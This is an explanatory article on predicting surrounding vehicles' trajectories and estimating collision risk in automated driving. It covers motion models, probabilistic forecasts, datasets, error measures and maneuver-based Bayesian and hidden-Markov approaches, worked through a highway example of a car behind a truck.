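# Predicting the motion of surrounding vehicles and estimating collision risk in automated driving

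## The place of trajectory prediction in an automated vehicle

In automated driving, trajectory prediction means estimating where other road users will be over the next few seconds, based on their past motion and the road around them. A vehicle needs these estimates because its maneuvers take time. At 30 m/s (108 km/h), a car covers 90 m in three seconds, and by then the gaps around it have changed.

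Estimating risk depends on prediction. Lefèvre, Vasquez and Laugier (2014), in *A survey on motion prediction and risk assessment for intelligent vehicles*, describe risk as the likelihood and severity of the damage a vehicle may suffer in the future, and they note that assessing it requires a model of how the situation will develop. The ego vehicle is the vehicle that makes the predictions, and the predictor is the model that the ego vehicle uses to make them. The target vehicle is the vehicle whose motion is predicted.

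### From sensors to brakes

The most common arrangement is a chain of separate modules. *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (Abdel Madjid, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) calls it detect-track-predict. A detector finds objects in data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. A tracker links each road user's detections over time into a track, a sequence of positions, speeds and headings. The predictor takes the tracks, often together with a map, and computes future positions up to a horizon, usually 3 to 8 seconds ahead. Given a road user's observed positions (x₁, y₁), …, (xₜ, yₜ), it predicts the positions (xₜ₊₁, yₜ₊₁), …, (xₜ₊ₕ, yₜ₊ₕ), where h is the number of time steps to the horizon.

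Risk estimation then compares the predicted paths with the ego vehicle's path and computes how close the vehicles come to a collision. The planner, the software that chooses the ego vehicle's trajectory, uses both the predictions and the risk estimate to discard dangerous options. When a human drives, there may be no planner, and the risk estimate directly triggers a warning or braking.

Errors at one stage of this chain affect the later stages. If the detector misses a car, the predictor cannot forecast its motion. If the tracker keeps a "ghost" track for an object that does not exist, the planner still receives a forecast for it. Learned predictors typically rely on the last 10 to 20 time steps of a track, as Abdel Madjid and colleagues report, while simple physical models need only the last one or two. A car that has just come into view from behind a truck does not yet have a long track.

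Some developers have merged the stages for this reason. One model can learn detection and prediction together, so training uses prediction errors to adjust the detector too, but engineers then find it harder to tell which part caused a bad result. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a partly merged design in commercial use. One component fuses camera, lidar and radar data, and a vision-language model interprets rare scenes. Both feed a decoder that predicts the behavior of other road users and generates trajectories for the ego vehicle. A separate onboard layer, outside the learned model, then checks that the generated trajectories are safe.

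### A car behind a truck

A simple highway scene shows what an automated vehicle has to predict. The ego vehicle drives at 30 m/s in the left of two lanes. A car in the right lane, the target vehicle, drives at 25 m/s, and its rear bumper is 25 m ahead of the ego vehicle's front bumper. The car is closing on a truck that drives at 20 m/s further ahead in the right lane.

If the car stays in its lane, the ego vehicle passes it safely. If it moves left and keeps its speed, the gap after t seconds is 25 − (30 − 25)t, which reaches zero at t = 5 s. This is the simplest form of the time to collision (TTC). The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the approval rules for fully automated vehicles in the EU, defines TTC for vehicles in line as distance divided by relative speed, provided that speeds do not change. The definition also takes the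 vehicles' paths into account, which is difficult here because the car has not yet changed lanes, and the TTC of 5 s indicates a danger only if it does.

The car's driver can brake behind the truck, pull out in front of the ego vehicle, or wait for the ego vehicle to pass and then pull out. Position and speed alone are not enough to predict which the driver will choose.

### What assistance and automation need from a prediction

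Automatic emergency braking can leave most of the anticipation to the driver, so it needs only a short prediction with few false alarms. The US safety standard for these systems, published in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), defines them by their ability to detect an imminent collision in or near the vehicle's path and apply the brakes. According to *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, Congress asked for a system that warns the driver and brakes if the driver fails to.

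UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), a UN rule for systems that help with steering and speed while a driver supervises, defines a collision as imminent if braking at less than 5 m/s² cannot avoid it. Suppose the car has moved left in front of the ego vehicle at a steady 25 m/s, with a gap of 25 m and a closing speed of 5 m/s. The ego vehicle can shed that 5 m/s within the gap by braking lightly, at 5²/(2 × 25) = 0.5 m/s². If it does not brake, the required deceleration reaches 5 m/s² when the gap has shrunk to 2.5 m, half a second before contact, ignoring the delay before the brakes take effect. The scene therefore meets the regulation's definition only in the last half second of the five, long after an attentive driver would have reacted.

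An automated driving system has no such driver to rely on. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sets out the industry's standard scale, in which systems at Levels 3 to 5 perform the whole driving task, including crash avoidance. Under UNECE's regulation, too, only these systems manage every situation reasonably expected in their operating conditions without the driver's input. The European Commission's rules separate functions that work within milliseconds, such as braking for an emerging hazard, from tactical functions that work over seconds, such as choosing a lane or accepting a gap. Tactical functions benefit from a forecast several seconds long because the ego vehicle must decide now whether to slow down behind the car ahead or pass it.

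Regulators have begun to set a human-level standard for this. In June 2026 a UN vehicle-standards forum approved the first global rules for automated driving systems. The rules require these systems to match or exceed a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). A competent driver would expect the car behind the truck to pull out. The draft UN Regulation on such systems is not yet in force, however. The United Nations (2026) notified the treaty's members of it on 30 July 2026, and they have six months to object.

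### Three families of motion model

Lefèvre and colleagues classify prediction models by what they assume about a vehicle's motion. Physics-based models assume that it depends only on the laws of physics. Maneuver-based models assume that it also depends on the maneuver the driver intends, where a maneuver is a named class of behavior such as keeping the lane or turning left. Interaction-aware models also assume that vehicles influence one another.

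The simplest physics-based model is constant velocity. It takes the current position x₀ and velocity v and computes

x(t) = x₀ + v·t.

Related models hold the acceleration or the turn rate constant. All of these are kinematic models, which describe motion without the forces that cause it. Dynamic models include quantities such as tire forces, but they need parameters that the ego vehicle's sensors cannot observe on other vehicles, so they are poorly suited to predicting other traffic.

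A constant-velocity model works as long as drivers keep their speed and direction. If the car in the right lane brakes for the truck at a steady 2 m/s², the error grows with the square of time. The model places the car too far forward by ½ × 2 × t², which is 1 m after one second, 9 m after three and 25 m after five. The model also can't predict a lane change before it begins. Just before the driver turns the wheel, the car's sideways speed is zero, so the model leaves it in the right lane at every future moment, however well the sensors have measured its speed. Lefèvre and colleagues therefore limit physics-based prediction to less than a second. This limit is reasonable when a car's behavior is changing but strict when it is cruising in its lane, where the same formula may hold for much longer.

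Adding acceleration helps only if the sensors measure it well. *SANDO* (2026), a planning system for unknown surroundings with moving obstacles, uses constant acceleration to estimate an obstacle's present state but constant velocity to forecast its motion. An error δv in speed shifts the predicted position by δv·t, whereas an error δa in acceleration shifts it by ½·δa·t², and trackers that derive acceleration from positions often get it badly wrong. *Learned Terminal Costs for Short-Horizon Model Predictive Control of Autonomous Trucks* (2026) instead forecasts with constant acceleration. For trucks in highway traffic, this gave smaller average errors at all five steps of a short horizon than a model in which each vehicle reacts to the gap ahead of it. The reactive model also wrongly assumed that any vehicle with no visible leader would speed up toward its maximum speed, which may have contributed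 to its larger errors.

Over longer horizons and in stop-and-go traffic, a constant-speed model is less accurate than a learned one. *A Generative Model for Closed-Loop Microsimulation of Signalized Intersections* (2026) compared a learned model with constant speed along the lane at 2, 5 and 10 seconds, and the learned model was more accurate at every horizon. The comparison estimated current speed from past motion in three ways, so that the result would not depend on one noisy estimate.

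Maneuver-based models address the failure to predict sideways motion. Some store typical paths from past traffic, match the start of a new track to them and continue along the best match. These have trouble with new road layouts, since the typical paths of one intersection fit only intersections of similar shape. Others first estimate which maneuver the driver intends, from cues such as position, speed, turn signal and the road's geometry, and then generate a path that carries it out. For the car behind the truck, such a model can predict a lane change before it begins. But it treats the car as moving independently of other traffic, so neither the slow truck ahead nor the fast ego vehicle behind affects the forecast.

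Interaction-aware models account for both the truck, which gives the driver a reason to pull out, and the ego vehicle, which gives the driver a reason to wait. The obstacle is computation, because n vehicles form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 vehicles make 45 pairs and 20 make 190. One early shortcut was to model how the surrounding traffic affects the target vehicle but ignore how the target affects the traffic. In 2014 Lefèvre and colleagues found few interaction-aware models, and judged that computing every vehicle's possible trajectories with them took too long for real-time risk assessment.

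The field has since moved toward learning from recorded traffic, and Abdel Madjid and colleagues divide predictors first into physics-based and learning-based ones. Many learned models, from recurrent networks such as LSTMs onward, take the neighbors' tracks as input and so count as interaction-aware in the older scheme. Being interaction-aware does not guarantee good performance. *From Cues to Horizons* (2026) shows a lane change from highD, a collection of drone recordings of German highways, in which several learned predictors continued straight ahead or nearly so. This is a single scene, chosen to show the advantage of a rival model, but the mistake is understandable. In the highD samples of *Multi-Scenario Highway Lane-Change Intention Prediction* (2025), lane keeping outnumbered left and right lane changes by about 29 to 1 to 1, even after steps to reduce the imbalance. A program that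 always predicted lane keeping would be right in about 94% of these cases but would miss every lane change.

### Probability for several futures

A single predicted path does not show how uncertain the prediction is, so some risk calculations cannot use it. *PRISA* (2026), a system that monitors intersections with roadside lidar, tested constant velocity and constant acceleration models as baselines but could not use their predictions in its risk measure, which needs a probability distribution over future positions.

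The standard distribution is the Gaussian, or bell curve. It is defined by its mean, where the curve peaks, and its standard deviation, which measures its width. About 95% of outcomes fall within two standard deviations of the mean. The Kalman filter, a common tracking method, represents a vehicle's state as a Gaussian. It predicts the next state with a motion model, corrects the prediction with the next measurement and repeats. To predict further ahead, it repeats only the prediction step, and the curve widens each time because no measurement corrects it.

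In the highway scene, a constant-velocity prediction puts the car's rear bumper 25 + 25 × 5 = 150 m ahead of the ego vehicle's present position after five seconds. If the speed estimate has a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s and everything else is exact, the predicted position has a standard deviation of 2.5 m, and about 95% of the probability lies between 145 and 155 m. If the driver brakes at 2 m/s², as before, the bumper ends up at 125 m, ten standard deviations from the mean, where the Gaussian gives practically no probability because it accounts only for error in the speed estimate, not for the driver changing speed or direction.

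A wider curve is a poor remedy. If keeping the lane and changing it were equally likely, a single Gaussian for the car's sideways position would peak on the line between the lanes, where few drivers stay. A mixture of Gaussians handles this better, with one bell curve for each distinct future and a weight for each curve:

p(x) = w₁·N₁(x) + w₂·N₂(x), with w₁ + w₂ = 1.

N₁ might describe the car's position if it keeps its lane, and N₂ its position if it moves left. Each possible future is a mode of the prediction and has its own probability.

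The weights are conditional probabilities. P(A | B), the probability of A given B, is the share of cases with B in which A also happens, or P(A and B) / P(B). In the highD samples above, about 1 in 31, or 3%, were left lane changes. That figure covers cars with an open road ahead as well as cars stuck behind trucks. The weight for the car in the example should be P(moves left | closing on a slower truck, with a faster vehicle behind in the left lane). Maneuver inference is the task of finding this probability, which may be very different from 3%.

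When there are several road users, a marginal prediction gives probabilities for each one separately, while a joint prediction gives probabilities for combinations of their motions. Suppose two cars are in the outer lanes of a three-lane highway, both beside the same gap in the middle lane. There is a 2% chance that both move into the gap, a 48% chance that only the left car does, a 48% chance that only the right car does, and a 2% chance that neither does. Each car's marginal probability of moving in is then 50%. A planner that has only the marginals and multiplies them gets a 25% chance that both cars move in, more than twelve times the true figure, because multiplying treats the drivers as independent when each is watching the other.

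In the highway scene, a marginal prediction for the car likewise averages over everything the truck may do. A joint prediction can give the car a high probability of changing lanes in futures where the truck stays ahead at 20 m/s, and a low probability in futures where it leaves at the next exit.

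## Choosing data, inputs and error measures

A learned predictor can estimate how likely a car behind a truck is to pull out only if its training data contain similar situations and its inputs include both the truck and the ego vehicle. Before training a model, developers choose the data, the inputs and the error measure they will use to select the best model.

### What the predictor receives

Developers usually place the coordinate origin at the target vehicle's current position, so that the model does not have to learn every location separately. Deo and Trivedi (2018), in *Convolutional Social Pooling for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction*, point one axis along the highway and the other across it. A lane change then looks the same on a straight road and on a bend, but the ego vehicle needs data on where the lanes run. Gadzhiev and Morochko (2026), in *Learned versus Kinematic Trajectory Prediction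 under Reduced Observation Frequency*, align the axis with the target's heading. This needs no lane data but depends on an accurate heading. The car in the highway scene covers 125 m in five seconds, and over that distance a heading error of 1° shifts a straight forecast sideways by 2.2 m, more than half a lane.

The lengths of the observed history and the prediction horizon vary between datasets. Deo and Trivedi use 3 s of history to predict 5 s. *Argoverse 2* (Wilson, Qi and colleagues, 2023) provides 5 s of history and 6 s of future. *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) describes Waymo's data, which has about 1 s of history and 8 s of future. A long history can reveal a slow drift toward the lane line, but it is not always available. Argoverse 2 has a complete track for the main target in every scene, so its standard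 test leaves out cars that have just come into view.

Lowering the sampling rate increases an LSTM's prediction error only modestly. Gadzhiev and Morochko trained a separate LSTM on Argoverse 2 for each of four rates. Compared with 10 positions per second, the average error was 3.1% higher at five per second, 10.1% higher at two and 20.3% higher at one. The error of a constant-acceleration model fell from 10.24 m to 5.98 m as the points became sparser, probably because noise then distorts the computed acceleration less. A 5 cm error in the latest position changes the computed acceleration by 5 m/s² at 10 positions per second but by only 0.05 m/s² at one per second.

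The form of the input can matter more than the rate. When Gadzhiev and Morochko gave their network only positions, its average error was 12.3 m, compared with 4.3 m for a constant-velocity model. The network had not learned to use the vehicle's speed, so they added the displacement since the previous point as an input.

Deo and Trivedi's model includes neighboring vehicles up to 90 feet (27 m) ahead of or behind the target, in its lane and the lanes beside it. That range may be enough in a traffic jam, but it is too short for the highway scene. If the target car is 4.5 m long, its front bumper is 29.5 m ahead of the ego vehicle's, so the model would leave out the ego vehicle, whose approach is the target driver's main reason to wait. *Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025) uses a 100 m radius, which requires more computation.

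Evidence on maps is mixed. In Ettinger and colleagues' tests, adding a road map to an LSTM cut its average error for vehicles from 2.63 m to 1.54 m, counting only the closest of six predictions. Adding traffic signals as well made almost no difference. When Wilson and colleagues added a map in a simpler way, their LSTM's error rose from 3.05 m to 5.07 m with a single prediction. A map therefore helps only if the model encodes it well. It probably adds less on a highway, where coordinates aligned with the road already contain much of the same information.

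### Separating training from test data

Developers fit a model on training data, choose between versions on validation data and measure the final error on test data. Wilson and colleagues randomly assign 80% of their scenes to training, 10% to validation and 10% to testing. *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that dataset publishers keep the future trajectories in the test data secret so that developers cannot tune their models to them.

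Randomly splitting overlapping windows of driving data into training and test sets can put nearly identical examples in both, which would let a model memorize much of the test. Deo and Trivedi cut their tracks into 8 s windows that start every 0.1 s, so neighboring windows share 7.9 s of driving. *MotionLM* (2023), which describes a predictor built like a language model, uses 1.1 million nine-second windows from about 103,000 Waymo recordings of 20 s each, and these windows also overlap. Deo and Trivedi split by trajectory, setting aside a quarter of them for testing, but the test vehicles still drove on the same roads in the same 15-minute periods as the training vehicles, often right beside them. Holding back whole roads or recordings separates the two sets more strictly.

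Argoverse has released the previously secret future trajectories in the Argoverse 2 test set, and Gadzhiev and Morochko downloaded them in October 2026. They fixed their hypotheses in advance and made every modeling choice on validation data, so their test is still fair. Readers of later papers will have to check whether other teams did the same.

### The main datasets

Highway datasets often come from cameras high above the road, which record every vehicle on a short stretch. City datasets mostly come from sensors on moving cars, which cover more roads but miss vehicles hidden behind others. The table's figures for NGSIM and highD come from *The highD Dataset* (Krajewski, Bock and colleagues, 2018), those for nuPlan come from Bouzidi and colleagues, and the rest come from Wilson and colleagues.

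| Dataset | Source | Size | Roads | Main defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NGSIM (highway part) | Cameras on tall buildings, 2005–2006 | 1.5 h, 9,206 vehicles | Two US highways, 5–6 lanes each way | Large tracking errors, no fast traffic |
| highD | Drone, 2017–2018 | 16.5 h, 110,000 vehicles | German highways, 2–3 lanes each way | Only sunny, calm daytime; little congestion |
| nuScenes | Sensors on cars | 5.5 h | Two cities | Small, two positions per second |
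| Argoverse 2 | Sensors on cars | 763 h, 250,000 scenes | Six US cities | No vehicle outlines, imperfect tracking |
| Waymo Open Motion Dataset | Sensors on cars | 574 h, 104,000 recordings | Six US cities | Smoothed tracks, driving from before 2021 |
| nuPlan | Sensors on cars | Over 1,300 h | City streets | Mostly uneventful driving |

The newer ETRI Trajectory Dataset, from a 2025 prediction challenge, adds driving data from South Korea. *COTTA* (2026) uses it to study adapting predictors to new places. Two vehicles recorded the dataset's 20,739 scenes on fixed routes in Daejeon and Sejong, so it offers far less variety of roads than Argoverse 2.

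NGSIM, from the US Department of Transportation, needs the most caution because its raw tracks contain false collisions, which a collision-warning model trained on them would learn from. Hundreds of traffic studies have relied on the data, which the Federal Highway Administration's *Interstate 80 Freeway Dataset* (2006) presented as the most detailed and accurate field data of its kind. *Exploring the impact of microscopic features of traffic on macroscopic patterns* (Punzo, 2014) reports that 4.0 to 12.4% of pairs of successive vehicles had physically impossible spacing. In one recording from Interstate 80, 7% of the minimum gaps were below zero, which would mean that the vehicles overlapped. According to Krajewski and colleagues, some of these false collisions arise when the tracker assigns two cars driving side by side to the same lane.

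Researchers disagree about how far the NGSIM data can be repaired. Montanino and Punzo, in *Making NGSIM data usable for studies on traffic flow theory*, remove outliers, reconstruct the missing parts of each track and then filter the remaining noise. Coifman and Li (2017), in *A critical evaluation of the Next Generation Simulation (NGSIM) vehicle trajectory dataset*, conclude that cleaning the published tracks alone cannot correct the errors. Their later comparison with the original video, *A New Method for Validating and Generating Vehicle Trajectories* (2022), supports this. Over 80 m of road, one truck's published position was wrong by up to 7.3 m, and a track can look smooth and plausible yet be wrong by several meters. *Spatial-Temporal Deep Embedding for Vehicle Trajectory Reconstruction from High-Angle Video* (2022) found most errors where vehicles changed speed in response to the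 one ahead, which is the behavior a model of a following vehicle most needs to learn.

For the highway scene, highD is the better choice. Its average position error is below 3 cm in each direction, and its cars typically drive at 120 km/h and its trucks at 80 km/h. *The ConScenD Dataset* (2021), which extracts test scenarios from highD, reports that highD has few low-speed scenes such as traffic jams. Each recording also covers only about 420 m of road, and the median vehicle is in view for 13.6 s. A car that gains on a truck at 5 m/s needs 20 s to close a gap of 100 m, so the data often show only part of such an approach.

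Waymo's tracks are cleaner than those an ego vehicle has while driving. Ettinger and colleagues produced them afterward with large models that used sensor data from before and after each moment, and found their accuracy similar to that of human labels. But smoothing can also remove real jerks and hard braking. In *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?*, Zhang, Chung and colleagues (2025) compared the data with helicopter video of driverless taxis in Phoenix from 2023 and found that the Waymo set contained too few short following distances and abrupt decelerations. The cities, years and driving software also differed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of smoothing, and it mainly concerns how automated vehicles drive. It is still a reason not to estimate the frequency of emergency braking from this dataset alone.

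### Why the recordings contain almost no collisions

Crashes are rare. If a car crashed once every 500,000 km, the 45,000 km of driving in highD would contain 0.09 crashes on average, and a developer would have to record 500 million km to get 1,000 crashes. Near misses are easier to find. Krajewski and colleagues report critical situations in highD, mainly from tailgating and risky lane changes, and extracted 850 cases in which a vehicle cut in from the right, as the car behind the truck may do.

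Crashes are so rare in recorded driving data that a model could be right in almost every case by always answering "no collision". This makes it very hard to train a model to recognize crashes directly, which is one reason to predict each vehicle's motion first and derive the risk from that.

This approach only partly solves the problem, because the recorded drivers almost always avoided a collision. If drivers in the data seldom pull out when a faster vehicle is 25 m behind, the predictor will give that move a low probability. A driver who has not checked the mirror is much more likely to pull out, but the tracks do not show whether a driver has checked. The forecast is therefore likely to underestimate the risk when the ego vehicle most needs a warning.

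Dataset publishers partly compensate for the rarity of interactions by selecting eventful scenes. Wilson and colleagues score each track for features such as unusual motion and closeness to the ego vehicle, and Ettinger and colleagues search for merges, lane changes, close encounters and high accelerations. Selection gives a model more interactions to learn from, but it also changes how often they appear in the data. If it raised the share of left lane changes from the 3% in the highD samples to 30%, a model would predict them too often, and a planner using those predictions would brake too often in ordinary traffic.

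Favoring targets that are hard to predict also makes simple models look worse than they are on an average drive. In the standard Waymo test, Ettinger and colleagues favor targets that do not travel straight or at constant velocity, so the constant-velocity model's average error of 11.0 m for vehicles does not measure how well it predicts a car cruising in its lane.

### Measuring the error

Most error measures start from the distance between the predicted and the true position. For a prediction s steps ahead, it is

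dₛ = √[(x̂ₛ − xₛ)² + (ŷₛ − yₛ)²],

where the hats mark predicted values. The average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance over all h steps, and the final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last step:

ADE = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₕ) / h, FDE = dₕ.

In the earlier case where the car brakes for the truck, the constant-velocity prediction is off by 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 m after one to five seconds, so its ADE is 11 m and its FDE is 25 m.

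The root mean squared error (RMSE) combines many test cases at the same step:

RMSEₛ = √(mean of dₛ² over all test cases).

Root-mean-square error (RMSE) gives large errors extra weight because it squares them. If a constant-velocity model is exactly right in nine cases out of ten, but is off by 25 m at five seconds in the tenth because the car brakes, the mean error at five seconds is 2.5 m and the RMSE is √(625/10) = 7.9 m.

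Many predictors output K guesses, often six. The best-of-K measures count only the closest:

minADE = min(ADE₁, …, ADE_K), minFDE = min(FDE₁, …, FDE_K).

The miss rate is the share of cases in which no prediction comes close enough. In Argoverse 2, a case is a miss if minFDE exceeds 2 m. This limit is the same in every direction, but a sideways error of 3.5 m puts a car in the wrong lane, while the same error lengthwise amounts to only 0.14 s of travel at 25 m/s. Ettinger and colleagues therefore set separate sideways and lengthwise limits, which increase with speed and prediction horizon.

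The negative log-likelihood (NLL) uses the whole predicted distribution. If p is the probability density that the model gave to the position the vehicle actually reached, then

NLL = −ln p.

Lower values are better. For a whole trajectory, developers add or average the values over the steps.

### A car that may go left or right

Suppose the highway has a third lane, to the right of the car and the truck, and that drivers in this position pass the truck on the left or the right equally often. Each lane is 3.5 m wide, so after five seconds the car is 3.5 m to the left or right of its present line. Three predictors forecast this sideways position. The first makes a single forecast halfway between the two outcomes, with a standard deviation of 3.5 m. The other two predict both outcomes, each with a standard deviation of 0.5 m, but differ in the probabilities they assign to them. RMSE is calculated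 from each predictor's most probable forecast, as in Deo and Trivedi's tests. If left and right are equally probable, the left forecast is used.

| Prediction | RMSE | minFDE | Miss rate | Mean NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on | 3.5 m | 3.5 m | 100% | 2.67 |
| Left 50%, right 50% | 4.9 m | 0 m | 0% | 0.92 |
| Left 99%, right 1% | 4.9 m | 0 m | 0% | 2.53 |

The straight forecast has the lowest RMSE because it is always wrong by 3.5 m, while a forecast of "left" is wrong by 7 m half the time. But the straight forecast keeps the car behind the truck, where no driver in the example stays. A model trained to minimize squared error will learn this average whenever its inputs do not indicate which way the driver will go.

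The best-of-K measures avoid that mistake but do not distinguish between the other two models. Both models include the true outcome among their predictions, so both get perfect scores, even though one assigns a probability of only 1% to a future that happens half the time. A planner that ignored futures with such a low predicted probability would be unprepared half the time. NLL does distinguish between the two models, because −ln p rises steeply as p, the probability assigned to the true outcome, approaches zero.

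Making more guesses also improves a best-of-K score, even if the model is no better at predicting motion. Ettinger and colleagues found that minADE kept improving as their model made more guesses. They proposed mean average precision, which penalizes confident wrong guesses and was best with three guesses at horizons of 3 and 5 s. Argoverse 2's leaderboard instead ranks models by brier-minFDE, which adds (1 − q)² to minFDE, where q is the probability the model assigned to the closest guess. In the example, this adds 0.25 for the model with equal probabilities and an average of 0.49 for the model that assigns 99% to the left.

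NLL has its own drawbacks. A single confident mistake can dominate the average, and the value has no direct physical meaning. It also depends on the unit of length. Converting a two-dimensional forecast from meters to feet raises its NLL by about 2.4 per position, although the prediction is the same.

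## Predicting by maneuver with classifiers and Bayesian networks

A forecast for the car behind the truck needs a weight for each possible future, and maneuver-based predictors find these weights in two steps. First they compute a probability for each maneuver from the car's motion and surroundings. Then they predict a distribution of trajectories for each maneuver, as if that maneuver were certain, and add the distributions together in proportion to their probabilities:

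p(x | e) = Σ P(m | e) · p(x | m, e), summed over all maneuvers m.

Here x is the car's future position, and e is the evidence, meaning everything the ego vehicle has observed.

### From a drift toward the line to a probability

Suppose that 10% of drivers who close on a truck, with a faster vehicle behind them in the left lane, pull out within the next five seconds. This is the prior probability of a lane change, the estimate before the ego vehicle considers the car's sideways motion. The car then drifts toward the lane line. Suppose that 54% of drivers who are about to pull out drift like this, but so do 14% of those who stay, because drivers wander a little within their lane. These two figures are the likelihoods of the drift. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by its likelihood and divides by the total:

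P(lane change | drift) = (0.54 × 0.10) / (0.54 × 0.10 + 0.14 × 0.90) = 0.054 / 0.180 = 0.30.

Out of 1,000 such drivers, 100 change lanes, and 54 of them drift first. The other 900 stay in their lane, but 126 of them also drift, so only 54 of the 180 drivers who drift change lanes. Drifting is almost four times as common among drivers who change lanes, but a driver who drifts is still more likely to stay.

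In the second step, the predictor assigns 30% of the probability to the paths into the left lane and 70% to the paths in the right lane. If it sent the planner only the more likely maneuver, the forecast would not include a lane change.

### Combining causes and effects

A Bayesian network extends this calculation to many pieces of evidence. It is a diagram of variables connected by arrows, in which each variable's probability depends on the variables that point to it. (A Bayesian neural network is a different model, a neural network with probability distributions for its weights.) Schreier, Willert and Adamy (2014), in *Bayesian, maneuver-based, long-term trajectory prediction and criticality assessment for driver assistance systems*, use a Bayesian network to infer the maneuvers of all vehicles in a scene, including lane changes, turns and following the road. They aim to recognize a collision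 several seconds in advance.

The network combines causal and diagnostic evidence. Causal evidence consists of reasons for or against a maneuver. In the highway scene, these are the slow truck ahead, the fast ego vehicle behind and the existence of a left lane. Diagnostic evidence consists of effects of the maneuver, such as the drift. Schreier (2016), in *Bayesian Environment Representation, Prediction, and Criticality Assessment for Driver Assistance Systems*, a doctoral thesis on the whole system, describes the network as three-layered. With causes c in the first layer, the maneuver m in the second and effects d in the third, Bayes' rule becomes

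P(m | c, d) = P(m | c) · P(d | m) / P(d | c).

The prior of 0.10 in the example is P(m | c). Only about 3% of the highD samples described earlier were left lane changes, and the example assumes that the truck and the ego vehicle together raise the probability to 10%. Causal evidence is available before the car moves sideways, so it can raise the probability of a lane change earlier than a drift can.

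Schreier provides a "trash" class for behavior that fits no named maneuver. Suppose a car swerves so violently that its motion has a likelihood of 0.001 under both lane keeping and lane changing. With only those two classes, Bayes' rule would leave the lane-change probability at its prior of 10%, because the two likelihoods are equal. If a trash class has a prior of 0.02 and a likelihood of 0.05 for such motion, it receives about half the probability, and the ego vehicle can treat the car as unpredictable. The class also covers places without lanes, such as parking lots, where the named maneuvers mean little. This helps explain how Schreier, Willert and Adamy (2016), in *An Integrated Approach to Maneuver-Based Trajectory Prediction and Criticality Assessment*, can present the method as suitable for arbitrary road environments.

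In the second step, each maneuver has its own stochastic process, a motion model with random components, because drivers carry out the same maneuver differently. A car moving into a lane 3.5 m away at a steady sideways speed has moved 2.3 m after two seconds if the lane change takes three seconds, but only 1.4 m if it takes five. Treating the duration as random spreads the predicted position over this range. Schreier then simulates many random outcomes of these models to compute a criticality measure, the time to critical collision probability.

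Schreier tested the resulting warnings in simulation, where the system suppressed false warnings, gave true ones in good time and also warned of near-collisions. Schreier also used an experimental vehicle with radars and a stereo camera to test how well the system maps its surroundings on real roads. The methods became part of PRORETA 3, a driver-assistance system for collision avoidance and automation. Simulations like Schreier's can show whether the predictions lead to sensible warnings, but recorded traffic is needed to measure how often a program recognizes what real drivers are about to do.

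### Updating the estimate with every frame

A tracker delivers new positions many times a second, and a hidden Markov model can use the whole sequence. Its hidden states are the maneuvers, which the ego vehicle cannot observe directly. Transition probabilities give the chance that a driver switches from one maneuver to another between time steps. At each step t, the model carries the old probabilities forward and applies Bayes' rule to the new observation oₜ:

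P(mₜ | o₁…oₜ) ∝ P(oₜ | mₜ) · Σ P(mₜ | mₜ₋₁) · P(mₜ₋₁ | o₁…oₜ₋₁).

The sum runs over the possible previous maneuvers, and the sign ∝ means that the model rescales the results to add up to one.

The formula treats each observation as new evidence, although it often repeats the previous one. A car near the lane line in one highD frame is still near it in the next, 0.04 s later. If the model counted the example's drift again in the next two frames, and the driver's maneuver did not change, the probability of a lane change would rise from 0.30 to 0.62 and then to 0.86 within 0.08 s, without any new information.

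Such overconfidence is one reason to check a model's calibration, the agreement between its probabilities and observed frequencies. *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty based on a recursive Bayesian filtering* (Kılınç, Kleikamp and Viti, 2026) does this for a hidden Markov model on highD and compares two ways of obtaining the model's likelihoods. One fits a mixture of Gaussians to the observations for each maneuver. If the truck hides another vehicle from the sensors, the model can leave out that vehicle's distance and speed by averaging over their possible values. The other trains a classifier and divides the probability it gives each maneuver by that maneuver's prior. The classifier works better with many inputs, but developers have to fill in missing values, and a model that treats a filled-in distance as a measurement may become overconfident.

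The interacting multiple model runs one Kalman filter for each maneuver. The filter that best predicts the next measurement gains probability, and transition probabilities again allow for a change of maneuver. *DNC-IMM* (Byun and Kong, 2026) adds a neural network that corrects the transition probabilities and likelihoods based on inputs such as gaps, relative speeds and the car's recent motion. The network cannot choose a maneuver directly, and the program limits the size of its corrections.

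Byun and Kong tested the model on highD at 1, 2 and 3 s before the car crossed the lane line, keeping the test recordings separate from the training recordings. Their measure, the F1 score, combines recall, the share of actual lane changes that a program recognizes, with precision, the share of its lane-change predictions that come true:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall).

The average score across lane keeping and left and right lane changes was 0.97 at 1 s, 0.96 at 2 s and 0.88 at 3 s. Without the neural corrections, it was 0.53, 0.54 and 0.45, because the model favored lane keeping too heavily. A hidden Markov model that favors recent observations scored 0.73, 0.77 and 0.60, while an attention-based network scored within 0.02 of Byun and Kong's model at every horizon.

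An engineer can watch the probabilities in such a model shift from lane keeping to a lane change as the car begins to move, and making the model readable in this way barely reduced its accuracy in the comparison. But most of the accuracy came from the neural corrections, and an engineer can't tell from the maneuver probabilities why the network made them.

### Classifiers trained on highway recordings

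Bayesian networks and hidden Markov models describe how each maneuver produces the evidence. A discriminative classifier instead learns P(m | e) directly from labeled examples, so it need not assume that pieces of evidence are independent. Wirthmüller, Schlechtriemen and colleagues (2019), in *Teaching Vehicles to Anticipate*, compared the two approaches on more than 30,000 km of highway driving, mainly around Stuttgart. They predicted the maneuvers of the test vehicles themselves, whose tracks were complete and accurate, but used only inputs that another vehicle could observe. The same classifiers would probably do worse on a car half hidden behind a truck.

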